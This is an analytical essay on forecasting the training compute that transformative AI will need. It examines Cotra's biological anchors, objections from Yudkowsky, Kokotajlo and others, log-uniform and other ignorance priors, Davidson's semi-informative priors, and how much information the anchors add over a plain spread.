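Yudkowsky regards the computation performed by evolution as irrelevant to AI. Karnofsky finds this hard to understand, since he thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did. He would accept objections to using evolution's computation as a median estimate. A commenter agreed that the computation needed to rerun all of evolution would be an upper bound, but thought the number too large to be useful for forecasting. Karnofsky replied that even this anchor, combined with Cotra's projections of growth, implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

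Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a rough figure, and people have tried to improve it in both directions. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, estimated how much computation the energy the Earth receives from the Sun could support. He converted energy to computation at the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy that computation requires, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought no animal came near that limit. Using the human brain's rate of converting energy into computation, they got 6 × 10^40. Using the rate for the whole human body, they got 2 × 10^40, which they offered as an improved upper bound.

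They published this as an unpolished draft, and the improvement is small. Their lower figure is a fifth of Cotra's, a difference of less than one order of magnitude in a range that spans seventeen. The close agreement between two different methods is mildly reassuring. But the conversion depends on how much computation the human brain performs. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the brain's speed, the energy-based figures would rise by several orders of magnitude.

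A more serious objection is that Cotra counted only the activity of neurons, while anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, raised this point in 2022. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, added that the simulation would also need bodies to connect the brains to their surroundings, and a way of searching through possible brain designs. The objection matters more for a bound than for a median, because 10^41 FLOP can serve as a bound only if it covers everything a working method needs.

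Nobody knows how much compute it would take to simulate a sufficient world. Ahuja and Schmidt list additions of 5 × 10^27 FLOP and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, based on Sempere's estimates, and these are too small to affect the total. They also list a blogger's estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. They spent about twenty hours trying to settle the question themselves, then gave up, partly because they couldn't tell how the compute would grow with the number of interactions. They also noted that shrinking the simulated world enough to make it feasible would mean guessing what evolution could have managed with, whereas the anchor was attractive because it was based on what evolution actually used.

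A rough calculation by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that simulating the environment could add little to Cotra's estimate. The estimate allows 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second of neural activity, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would not change the rounded total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10-by-10-metre square, which he put at roughly the power of a high-end graphics card. He thought this was probably enough for quite detailed physics, but noted that the answer depends on how finely the simulation has to model small animals. If every nematode worm needed a modest graphics card, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

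Erdil also suggested that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. People can only observe a history that led to them, so Earth may have produced intelligence far faster than a typical planet would. He thought this could raise the evolution anchor by up to six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn argued in the other direction that evolution is such an inefficient way to search that the anchor deserves only 3% of the weight, compared with Cotra's 10%.

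Attempts to lower the evolution figure move it by less than one order of magnitude, while the objections that would raise it could move it by many. So 10^41 FLOP is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of the compute needed to literally rerun evolution. Its value as a ceiling depends mainly on the widely shared expectation that nobody will need a literal rerun.

### Whether the lifetime figure is a floor

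The lifetime anchor, 10^24 FLOP, is the lowest in the range, but it may not be a minimum. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, regards even 10^27 FLOP as low, because human designs usually fall short of natural ones. Cotra told Filan that eyes are smaller than cameras, take less energy to make, and are equivalent to many more megapixels. She also gave the example of solar panels, which convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture. Engineers can evidently beat nature on some measures, and nobody knows whether the computation needed for learning will be one of them.

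Yudkowsky is sure that AI software can be far more efficient than the brain. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for the computation it does. Evolution came close to a physical limit with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, but it had more than 1.5 billion years to refine that enzyme. General intelligence is much newer, and Yudkowsky expects the brain's methods of thinking to be less than 1% efficient. He prefers to set the limit by imagining a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Karnofsky doesn't dispute what is possible in principle, but he wouldn't bet on AI software in the coming decades being well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain.

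Part of this disagreement disappears because Cotra's compute requirement refers to the algorithms of 2020, when nobody had Yudkowsky's textbook. A brain's lifetime of computation could have been a fair minimum for that year and still be far more than researchers will eventually need. In Cotra's model, any discovery that reduces the compute needed counts as algorithmic progress, and the textbook would be an extreme case.

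Her forecast does have a floor, at 10^23 FLOP, but it comes from her market adjustment, not from biology. The market adjustment is a much firmer argument than the comparison with a human lifetime. Each time a company trains a larger system and the economy changes little, the floor rises, regardless of how much computation a brain performs.

### Are the middle anchors already ceilings?

Kokotajlo accepts the long-horizon network as a soft upper bound, and thinks the lower medium-horizon anchor is probably one too. His main argument is a thought experiment in the essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He asks what researchers could have built with the ideas of 2020 if they had suddenly had 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computation, or a trillion times as much. They might have trained a vastly larger version of AlphaStar on a huge library of games, or evolved neural networks inside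 a simulated world. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a trillion times more is about 10^35, a little above Cotra's median of 3 × 10^34 for the medium horizon. If at least one of those projects would probably have produced transformative AI, the requirement is probably below 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra put 35% of her probability on the long-horizon network anchor, the evolution anchor and compute requirements beyond any anchor. Kokotajlo would move much of that probability to lower requirements, which makes his dates considerably earlier. Karnofsky refers readers to Kokotajlo's essay for a sense of "swimming in compute", but he expects that abundance around 2060 and still worries that long-horizon tasks might be necessary.

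So the disagreement between them is largely about horizon length. Alexander's 2026 retrospective offers some evidence on this. He writes that AI systems could by then do most tasks that take a person seconds, were working their way through tasks that take hours, and were close to managing tasks that take a day. He doubts that transformative AI needs a horizon of years, since people divide long projects into shorter ones and many employees of AI companies may not stay for a year. He also reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

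That guess supports Kokotajlo on the long-horizon anchor more than on the medium one. Cotra's medium band stops at about a week and a half. In her formula, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so a one-month horizon would take about eighty times as much compute as one in the middle of the medium band, or roughly 2.5 × 10^36 FLOP. The comparison is loose because her horizon concerns feedback during training, while Alexander is describing the length of task a finished system can complete. A system might learn to do a month's work from much shorter exercises, as Kokotajlo's view requires. For now, 10^38 FLOP looks like a fairly safe ceiling, and 3 × 10^34 FLOP a bolder one.

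When Kokotajlo runs Cotra's model, he replaces all six anchors with his own probabilities for each order of magnitude of compute, which he bases on the anchors and other evidence.

### A requirement that moves between the ends

Yudkowsky rejects the anchors but suggests a better way to use them for people who insist on doing so. He suggests they keep two, the computation that evolution used to produce brains and the computation that a single brain uses, and picture the compute required for AI falling from the first towards the second as researchers learn more. In 1960, he says, people knew so little about minds that, even with an unlimited computer, their quickest way to build a mind might have been a giant evolutionary tournament between programs, using around 10^43 FLOP. By 2020, researchers had gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, and this had moved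 the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain. He expects later discoveries to move it further.

In Cotra's model, the range of seventeen orders of magnitude reflects uncertainty about a single number, the training compute required in 2020. In Yudkowsky's picture, the requirement falls through much of that range over time, so a forecaster has to estimate where it is now and how fast it is falling.

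Yudkowsky's account is closer to Cotra's than he suggests. A fall of ten orders of magnitude in sixty years means halving about every 1.8 years on average, only slightly faster than the two to three years Cotra assumed. They differ over whether the fall is steady. Yudkowsky thinks most of it comes in sudden jumps when somebody finds a new method, and that a few researchers may already know of one that forecasters have never heard of. He therefore advises against estimating the speed of the fall by eye, and calls his own suggestion a "clever argument" for people who will make the mistake of using biology anyway.

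## The case for a plain spread over compute

Kokotajlo, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky all rely on judgments about AI that a newcomer can't check, such as how long the tasks a model trains on must be, or how much better than natural selection engineers can do. A reader with no opinion on these matters could decline to choose among them. On this view, someone who knows only the possible range of the compute requirement should give every order of magnitude in it the same probability.

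A log-uniform prior is easier to specify and check than Cotra's distribution, which needs a median and a spread for each of six anchors, plus seven weights. She set many of these values by hand. The log-uniform prior needs only two endpoints, so it has no weights that its user could adjust to make the forecast date look respectable. A critic who disagrees with an endpoint can change it and recalculate the result on paper.

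A commenter under Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky defended the even spread as a rule for unknown numbers in general. Suppose you believe that 10^43 FLOP would be enough to build a system and that 10^23 would not. With nothing else to go on, the commenter would put the chance that 10^33 is enough at 50%, and the chance that 10^27 is enough at 20%. Another commenter found this wild, since nobody thinks that a rerun of evolution is a fifth of the way to working once developers have four more orders of magnitude of compute. The defender replied that the 20% covers every method, that nobody would rely on this consideration alone, and that the figure was still better than the estimates most communities hold.

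### Why orders of magnitude

Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same reasoning when he treated cases as equally probable because he had no reason to expect one more than another. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and showed how it goes wrong. Suppose you know only that a substance has a specific volume (the volume of one unit of mass) between 1 and 3. If you spread your probability evenly over specific volume, the median is 2. Density is one divided by specific volume, so it must lie between 1/3 and 1. If you spread your probability evenly over density instead, the median density is 2/3, which makes the median specific volume 1.5 rather than 2, even though you know nothing more about the substance.

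Joseph Bertrand had found a similar problem in geometry in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

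Compute has the same problem. A forecaster might be indifferent over the number of FLOP, its logarithm, or the year in which developers can first afford the training run. To compare the last with the others, suppose affordable compute starts at 10^24 FLOP and grows at invented rates of tenfold every three years for thirty years, then tenfold every six years. Affordable compute then reaches 10^41 FLOP after 72 years.

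| Spread evenly between 10^24 and 10^41 over | Median requirement (FLOP) | Chance that it is below 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 5 × 10^40 | About one in a hundred billion |
| The logarithm of FLOP | 10^32.5 | 35% |
| Years, with the invented growth rates | 10^35 | 25% |

If growth never slowed, the last two rows would agree, because each order of magnitude would take the same time.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed in *Theory of Probability* (1939) that anyone ignorant of a positive quantity x should use a prior proportional to 1/x. This is the log-uniform prior, which gives the same weight to the range from 10 to 100 as to the range from 100 to 1,000. Jeffreys liked it because it treats a quantity and its powers alike. It reconciles Keynes's two answers about the substance, because an even spread over the logarithm of the volume is also an even spread over the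 logarithm of the density. Both give a median volume of about 1.73.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued from units instead, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). If you know nothing about the scale of a quantity, changing the units you measure it in shouldn't change what you believe. Someone who counts compute in FLOP and someone who counts it in multiples of GPT-3's training run are equally ignorant, so they should use the same function. If one unit is a times as large as the other, the prior p must satisfy

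p(x) = a × p(a × x)

for every positive a. Setting x to 1 gives p(a) = p(1) / a, so the prior has to fall off as 1/x. The proof is exact only for a prior without ends, because anyone who believes that the answer lies between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP already knows something about its scale.

The defender commenting under Karnofsky's reply didn't insist on a log-uniform prior either. For an unknown number between 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), the defender would put the median near 2^(2^50), whereas a log-uniform prior puts it near 2^(2^99). The defender also thought an unknown number was much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31, though both ranges span five orders of magnitude.

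Taken literally, that intuition calls for an even spread over the logarithm of the exponent. Between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, the median would then be about 10^31.4, with a 42% chance of a requirement below 10^30. These figures are fairly close to the ordinary log-uniform ones, but they depend on the units. Someone who counts in petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) has exponents from 9 to 26 and gets a median of about 10^30.3 FLOP. Taking only one logarithm avoids this problem, which is a decent reason not to take a second.

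### Something has to supply the ends

A log-uniform prior with no bounds is not a probability distribution, because its probabilities cannot sum to one. It gives every order of magnitude the same probability, and there are infinitely many orders of magnitude, so the total is infinite if that probability is above zero and zero if it isn't. Equivalently, the area under 1/x between A and B is ln(B/A), which grows without limit as B rises or as A falls towards zero.

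Statisticians call such a prior improper, and they often use one anyway because a few measurements are usually enough to turn it into a proper distribution. But nobody can measure how much compute transformative AI requires. The only data are systems that failed to be transformative. These raise the lower end of the prior, as they do the floor in Cotra's model, but the range above stays infinite however many failures accumulate, so the prior remains improper.

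The upper end therefore matters most, and it is hard to find one outside biology. One candidate comes from *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002), which calculates that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. A spread from 10^24 to 10^120 gives each order of magnitude about 1%. Its median is 10^72 FLOP, and it gives an 82% chance that the requirement exceeds all the computation that evolution used. This spread is much closer to pure ignorance than one that stops at 10^41, but it also implies with high confidence that nobody alive will see transformative AI.

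The evolution anchor prevents that, but the two commenters disagreed about how much it contributes. The sceptic asked what would change if a rerun of evolution took 10^60 FLOP instead of 10^43. The defender answered that the range would cover about forty orders of magnitude instead of twenty, which would cut the probability of a typical order from 5% to 2.5%, and considered that a large change. More fundamentally, the sceptic objected that the compute one method needs shouldn't determine the odds for another. Neural networks might stop improving at some size and never reach the required capability, in which case the compute needed to simulate evolution would be no guide to them.

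The sceptic is right about neural networks alone. But if a rerun of evolution would work, Karnofsky's ceiling still holds, though it doesn't settle how to distribute the probability below it. Spreading the probability evenly is a guess about how much less compute the best available method tends to need than brute force. The defender offered some support for this guess, saying that in ordinary computer science, reductions as large as from 10^40 operations to 10^30 seem routine, and that the slow and fast algorithms are often closely related. The defender admitted that the evidence from machine learning was thinner.

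Anyone who borrows 10^41 FLOP as the upper end accepts Karnofsky's main claim, that evolution's computation is evidence about how much AI will need, but not the rest of Cotra's model. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that claim, so he can't consistently use the plain spread. The plain spread is close to Karnofsky's argument about bounds with everything between the bounds removed.

The plain spread is also fairly robust to errors in its endpoints. If simulating every nematode's surroundings pushed the evolution figure up to 10^48 FLOP, as in Kokotajlo's pessimistic case, the probability on each order of magnitude would fall from about 6% to about 4%.

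### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, made the most thorough attempt to forecast AI from near-ignorance in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asked what you should believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had since received only yearly reports on how much effort was going into it and whether it had succeeded. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Cotra's milestone is related but different.

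Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. If they initially consider every chance of sunrise between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1) / (N + 2). Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the sixteen years to 2036 is about 20%.

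Davidson rejected that figure. The rule implies that somebody in 1956 should have given the first year of research a 50% chance of producing AGI, and the later probabilities inherit the mistake. His replacement lets the forecaster choose the first-year probability. In the simplest version, if that probability is 1/γ, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next one is

1 / (γ + n)

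Laplace's rule sets γ to 2. Davidson chose 300, after considering how often researchers achieve ambitious goals and how often a technology transforms work and society. That value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

Counting years ignores how fast the effort is growing, so he also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. He used biology in this version, although he thought doing so departed from the spirit of the exercise and said he didn't literally believe any of the hypotheses. He put the lifetime and evolution anchors in separate models instead of spreading probability between them, with a 50% chance of success by 10^24 FLOP in the lifetime model and by 10^41 in the evolution model.

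Davidson's report contains a log-uniform model that runs from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP. He called the lower figure brain debugging compute. It is the compute needed to run something as powerful as a human brain for two weeks, since developers would need at least that long to find the faults in an AGI.

Spreading the probability evenly over twenty orders of magnitude would give each 5%, but Davidson set aside 20% for requirements above the evolution figure, which leaves 4% each. By 2020, training runs had ruled out about 2.7 orders, so about 89% of the probability remained. If the largest run of 2036 cost $100 million and computation had become a hundred times cheaper, compute would have grown by another 3.3 orders, which hold about 13%. Dividing that 13% by the remaining 89% gives 15%.

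| Chance of AGI by 2036 | Largest run costs $100 million | Largest run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor as the median | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor as the median | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform, 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | 15% | 29% |
| Compute compared with research effort, no biology | 7% | 13% |
| Average of the four | 11% | 20% |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending had passed the cheaper case thirteen years early. In 2021 Davidson had given that case slightly more weight than the other, and his central figure for the compute models was 15%. He averaged these with models based on years and researchers, allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible, and ended with about 8%. He thought anything from 1% to 18% was defensible.

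The even spread produced the highest figures in the table, which may surprise readers who expect an ignorance prior to be cautious. Those figures depend heavily on the upper end of the range. Raising it from 10^41 to Lloyd's 10^120, with nothing set aside, lowers the 15% to about 3.5%.

The log-uniform model and Davidson's rule are both meant to express ignorance, but failure changes their forecasts in opposite directions. Under Davidson's rule, each failed trial lowers the chance that the next will succeed, because failure suggests that the problem is hard. Under a log-uniform prior with a fixed upper end, each failure rules out part of the range, so the chance of success in the next part rises. On the range from 10^24 to 10^41, the first order of magnitude has a 1/17 chance. If that fails, the next has a 1/16 chance. After ten failures the next has a 1/7 chance, and if all the others fail,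 the last is certain to succeed.

Which response is right depends on whether the forecaster believes in the upper limit. Davidson's rule works badly with upper limits. Suppose AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and you are 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each order of magnitude counts as a trial, his rule makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23, because its long tail can shrink to 10% only if success usually comes early. If you are 95% sure, the rule makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^21. Davidson recommended a log-uniform distribution to anyone who trusts their upper limit, so he endorses the plain spread if someone can justify that limit.

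Davidson's rule needs no ceiling, but only because it requires a first-trial probability instead. A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer on Davidson's method, called the prior "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial, let alone a sensible probability for one. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the trials needn't be literally real, as long as the resulting distribution over total effort is reasonable. That still leaves the first-trial probability to be chosen, and it matters more than any other input. When a trial is a year, lowering it from 1/100 to 1/1000 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 1.5%.

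After the investigation, Davidson distrusted priors justified by simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. The log-uniform prior is one of these, though he still gave it a quarter of the weight in his compute models. He advised forecasters to base a prior on a broader class of comparable cases wherever they can, and preferably on several such classes.

### More uncertain does not mean later

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and forecasters who want to be modest sometimes aim for as much of it as possible. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character named Humbali argues for this approach. Humbali notes that Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI well before 2050, so Yudkowsky's probability is concentrated in fewer years than Open Philanthropy's and has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards the more spread-out distribution,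 which would make his median later.

Yudkowsky answers that the argument proves too much. Someone who knew only that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI might reason that it will probably take about as long again, and so put the median 50,000 years from now. That distribution has far more entropy than Open Philanthropy's, but it gives AGI only a 1% or 2% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who simply announced that figure would sound overconfident.

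Humbali falls back on claiming that a median thirty years out is about as uncertain as a person can be, because a later median would mean being confident that AGI won't come within thirty years and an earlier one would mean being confident that it will. He is treating his own estimate as the definition of ignorance, and so expects anyone with an earlier or later median to justify it.

His mistake is easy to see when the forecast is over compute instead of time. The past rules out early dates and nothing rules out late ones, so spreading probability over more years almost always moves the median later. But the range of compute is bounded at both ends, so a wider spread can lower the median. Someone convinced by the long-horizon anchor has a median of 10^38 FLOP. If they lose confidence and return to an even spread across the orders of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^41, their median drops to 10^32.5,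 which brings the forecast date closer.

Maximising entropy also does not settle which variable to spread probability over. Between two fixed endpoints, the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform over whatever variable the forecaster chose, whether FLOP, the logarithm of FLOP or years. Jaynes, the method's main proponent, recognised this and defined entropy for continuous quantities relative to a starting distribution. The forecaster has to justify that starting distribution with some other argument, such as Jaynes's own about units.

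A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced Davidson's work, shows how far the choice of what to count can move a forecast. The commenter counted people instead of years. If the group of people who think about when AI will arrive is growing exponentially, most of its members live near the end of the period, so if you are a random member, you should expect to live then too. The median arrival date is then one doubling of the group away. Yudkowsky's invented forecaster spread the same ignorance over years and got 50,000 years.

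Elsewhere in the dialogue, Yudkowsky does allow for something like an ignorance prior. He says that when the search for a sharper model fails, a forecaster should put numbers on the uncertainty and remember that they describe the forecaster's own state of mind. Someone who knows more can fairly hold a narrower distribution and shouldn't be accused of overconfidence for it. A defender of a plain spread can accept this rule, because it allows the spread as a starting point for people who have nothing better without requiring it of people who do.

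### Cotra's distribution as the starting point

One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that someone under total Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty too deep to put odds on), with no intuitive model of how AGI comes about, would do well to adopt Open Philanthropy's distribution as a prior. The commenter's own forecast relied more on extrapolating benchmark scores and on how impressive AI systems were becoming than on the anchors.

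The suggestion is odd because the same commenter suspected that the weights on the anchors were tuned to give a median that readers would find psychologically plausible, and counted this as a strength. In the commenter's view, many educated people treat quantities like the brain's computation as lower bounds on what AI needs, and so conclude that AI is a century away. A credible median could persuade them to put real probability on earlier years, and they could then discount the larger anchors themselves.

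Somebody replied that the numbers were more directly useful. If you began with no idea whether AGI was one year away or 10,000, learning how much computation the brain and evolution had used should greatly reduce your uncertainty. You still wouldn't know how efficiently AI systems use compute relative to brains, but forecasters can study that by comparing how much compute current and older systems needed to match people at various tasks.

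That reply supports the plain spread equally well, which uses the evolution figure and needs no opinion about the middle of the range. Adopting Cotra's distribution also means accepting her weights, which a person with no model of how AGI comes about cannot check. That person would be trusting her judgment, which can be reasonable, since she spent far longer on the question than most of her readers will. The commenter also avoided Humbali's error by recommending the distribution only to people who have no view of their own. Whether such a person should prefer her distribution to the plain one depends partly on how far her weights move the probability of each order of magnitude from 6%.

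## How much probability the anchors move

Cotra assigned weights to anchors, so comparing her weights with a log-uniform prior requires spreading them over orders of magnitude. The calculation below, which is not hers, applies the formula for information gain to her weights and to the rounded anchor values that most later discussions use: 10^24, 10^30, 10^33, 10^36 and 10^41 FLOP. The genome and medium-horizon anchors are both at 10^33, so their weights add together.

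Cutting the range from 10^24 to 10^41 halfway between each anchor and the next makes five cells, each containing one anchor. The log-uniform prior gives each cell probability in proportion to its width in orders of magnitude, so a cell three orders wide gets 3/17, or 17.6%.

Cotra's weights on the anchors add up to 90%. She gave the other 10% to requirements above every anchor and drew it as a dummy curve. The curve's position made no difference to her dates, so it doesn't represent a particular amount of compute. Dividing the anchor weights by 0.9 makes them add up to 100%.

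| Compute requirement (FLOP) | Width in orders | Log-uniform (q) | Anchor weights (p) | log2(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^27 | 3 | 17.6% | 5.6% | −1.67 |
| 10^27 to 10^31.5 | 4.5 | 26.5% | 22.2% | −0.25 |
| 10^31.5 to 10^34.5 | 3 | 17.6% | 44.4% | +1.33 |
| 10^34.5 to 10^38.5 | 4 | 23.5% | 16.7% | −0.50 |
| 10^38.5 to 10^41 | 2.5 | 14.7% | 11.1% | −0.40 |

The information gain is the average of the last column, weighted by p:

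information gain = Σ p × log2(p / q) ≈ 0.32 bits

That is small compared with the maximum of 4.1 bits. A forecaster would gain as much by ruling out a little over three of the seventeen orders of magnitude and treating the rest as equally likely.

The last column also gives the number of bits by which Cotra's weights outscore the plain spread if the true requirement lies in that cell. They do so only in the middle cell, and the plain spread gives the right cell a higher probability if the requirement is anywhere else between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. The 0.32 bits are the expected gain from switching to Cotra's weights if they are correct, and the expected loss is about 0.30 bits if the plain spread is correct.

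The anchors hardly change the median forecast, which is 10^32.5 FLOP under the log-uniform prior and 10^33 under the anchors if each weight is spread evenly over its cell. They change the low end much more. The log-uniform prior gives a 23.5% chance that the requirement is below 10^28 FLOP. Cotra's weights give 5.6% if all the short-horizon weight stays at 10^30, and 10.5% if it is spread over its cell.

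Yet Cotra relied least on biology at the low end. The lifetime figure came from biology, but she gave that anchor only 5% because of her market argument and because machines need far more training examples than people do. A defender of the plain spread could accept both arguments and put less probability on the low end without using any of the other anchors.

The gain also depends heavily on who sets the weights. Equal weights on all six anchors would gain 0.13 bits, mainly because two anchors land on the same value. In a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dropped the genome anchor and gave 20% to each of the other five. His weights gain 0.03 bits, so they are practically the same as the ignorance prior.

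### What the two ends are worth

The log-uniform prior in the table already uses the lifetime and evolution anchors as its endpoints. To find out what those are worth, start from a range that owes less to them. Suppose the lower end is 10^23 FLOP, roughly the computation that GPT-3 took, and the upper end is 10^60, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt listed for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. That range covers 37 orders of magnitude. Narrowing it to the seventeen between the lifetime and evolution anchors gains

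log2(37 / 17) ≈ 1.1 bits

This is about 3.5 times what the weights add afterwards. Nearly all of it comes from the upper end, because moving the lower end from 10^23 to 10^24 adds less than 0.1 bits.

The figure of 1.1 bits depends on the arbitrary upper end of 10^60. If the prior's range had stopped at 10^45, Erdil's estimate from the energy of sunlight, Cotra's endpoints would contribute 0.4 bits. If it had run to 10^120, Lloyd's figure for the whole observable universe, they would contribute 2.5. The endpoints contribute as much as the distribution between them when the prior's upper end is about 10^44. Anyone whose prior extended well above that learns more from Cotra's endpoints than from how she distributed probability between them.

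This calculation treats the evolution estimate as a hard ceiling, but Cotra didn't. If her remaining 10% of probability is spread evenly from 10^41 to 10^60, the range contributes 0.64 bits and the weights 0.28, for a total of 0.92 bits. The ends of the range still account for about two-thirds of the total, and the more important end is the evolution estimate, on which she had spent the least time.

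### Different cuts and wider curves

The choice of five cells could affect the result. Five equal cells of 3.4 orders of magnitude each give 0.31 bits. Merging the two lowest cells and the two highest, which leaves three, gives 0.28 bits. The result is stable under changes like these because most of it comes from the 44% of probability in the middle.

The anchor values matter more than the cuts. In the Alignment Newsletter, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that Cotra's distributions for the three neural network anchors are centred on about H × 10^30 FLOP, where H is the horizon in seconds. The rounded values of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 therefore match horizons of one second, 1,000 seconds and a million seconds, the shortest in each of her three bands. Her own medians are higher because they use the middle of each band.

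Cotra also did not think the requirement would fall exactly on an anchor, and all her distributions were wide. The last two rows of the next table roughly account for this by putting a bell curve on each of her medians, applying her market adjustment, and cutting off whatever falls outside the range. They use one width for all six anchors, although two of her own curves were lopsided and her genome curve was narrower than the neural network curves.

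| How the anchors are represented | Gain over log-uniform (bits) | Median (FLOP) | Chance below 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each requirement within one order of a rounded anchor | 2.1 | 10^33 | 6% |
| Rounded anchors, five cells | 0.32 | 10^33 | 10% |
| Cotra's medians, six cells | 0.42 | 10^34.8 | 4% |
| Cotra's medians, standard deviation of three orders | 0.23 | 10^34 | 6% |
| Cotra's medians, standard deviation of five orders | 0.13 | 10^33.8 | 10% |

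The gain is far above half a bit only in the first row, which describes a forecaster who thinks one of the anchors must be right to within a factor of ten. Nobody has claimed that. On the widest curves the gain is 0.13 bits, but part of that comes from the market adjustment, which anyone using the plain spread could also apply. With the adjustment applied to both, the gain is about 0.06 bits.

With Cotra's own medians, the anchors put the forecast's median between one and slightly more than two orders of magnitude above the log-uniform median. The information gain is still small because it compares whole distributions, and two wide distributions can overlap almost completely even when their medians are a hundredfold apart. For somebody planning around a central date, the shift in the median may matter more than the information gain.

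All of these medians leave out the 10% probability that Cotra reserved for compute requirements above every anchor. Including it raises the five-cell median from 10^33 to about 10^33.4, and the median of the widest curves by nearly an order of magnitude.

### Why the combined forecast stays wide

In a weighted mixture like Cotra's, the probability of any requirement is the weighted average of the probabilities that the six distributions give it. If one anchor puts some probability on 10^25 and another puts some on 10^40, the mixture includes both and never resolves the disagreement. Adding an anchor that disagrees with the rest makes the forecast wider, however careful the work behind that anchor.

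The forecast's width comes from disagreement between the anchors and uncertainty within each one, and the two variances add. With the rounded values and Cotra's weights, the disagreement has a standard deviation of about 3.9 orders of magnitude, or a variance of about 15. If each anchor also has a standard deviation of five orders, that adds 25, for a total variance of about 40 and a standard deviation of about 6.3 orders. Disagreement between the anchors therefore accounts for a little over a third of the variance, and the forecast would still have a standard deviation of five orders if all six medians agreed.

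David Roodman, then a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, objected to the mixture when he reviewed a draft in April 2020. He found it "pragmatic and humble" but thought it discarded information, because in principle the frameworks all measure the same quantity and so ought to agree, and a mixture doesn't use that fact. The textbook Bayesian method for combining several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions point by point and rescale the result to sum to one.

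When the distributions are bell curves, the combined mean is an average of the separate means, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The precisions add, so the combined curve is narrower than any of the originals. Six curves with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude each would give a combined standard deviation of 5/√6, or about two orders. Surveyors combine several readings of the same distance this way, and the method is sound when the errors in the readings are independent.

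Roodman himself noted that multiplying two curves that barely overlap can give a product centred in the "no-man's-land" between them. Suppose one method gives 10^24 FLOP and another gives 10^41, each with a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude. Their product is centred on 10^32.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the combined estimate concentrates its probability around a value that is almost impossible under either method. Most people would conclude that at least one of the methods is broken. Roodman offered the mathematics less as a way to combine estimates than as a reason to ask what could reconcile the frameworks.

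Readers of his review mostly sided with Cotra. Her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors describe different ways the first transformative system might turn out, and only one can be true. Multiplying their probabilities would be like multiplying the probability of rain by the probability of dry weather. One reader described her approach as Bayesian model averaging, which averages the predictions of rival models, weighted by the probability of each model. Another thought Roodman would be right if each anchor were separate evidence about the same requirement.

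The anchors aren't independent estimates, either. Every anchor except evolution starts from the same estimate of the brain's speed, so an error in that estimate shifts five of the six together. Cotra also set some anchors partly by comparing them with others. She thought researchers could probably improve on natural selection, and she could have lowered the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude for that reason. She left it at 10^41 partly because a lower figure would have fallen below the long-horizon network anchor. If six estimates each have a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and their errors are correlated at 0.5, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to about 3.8 orders, compared with about two if the errors were independent.

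Another reader of the review suggested a different family of rules. The forecaster should take the smallest of several thresholds if meeting any one of them is enough for transformative AI, and the largest if a system has to meet them all. The forecaster could also apply these rules to particular groups of anchors and mix the results.

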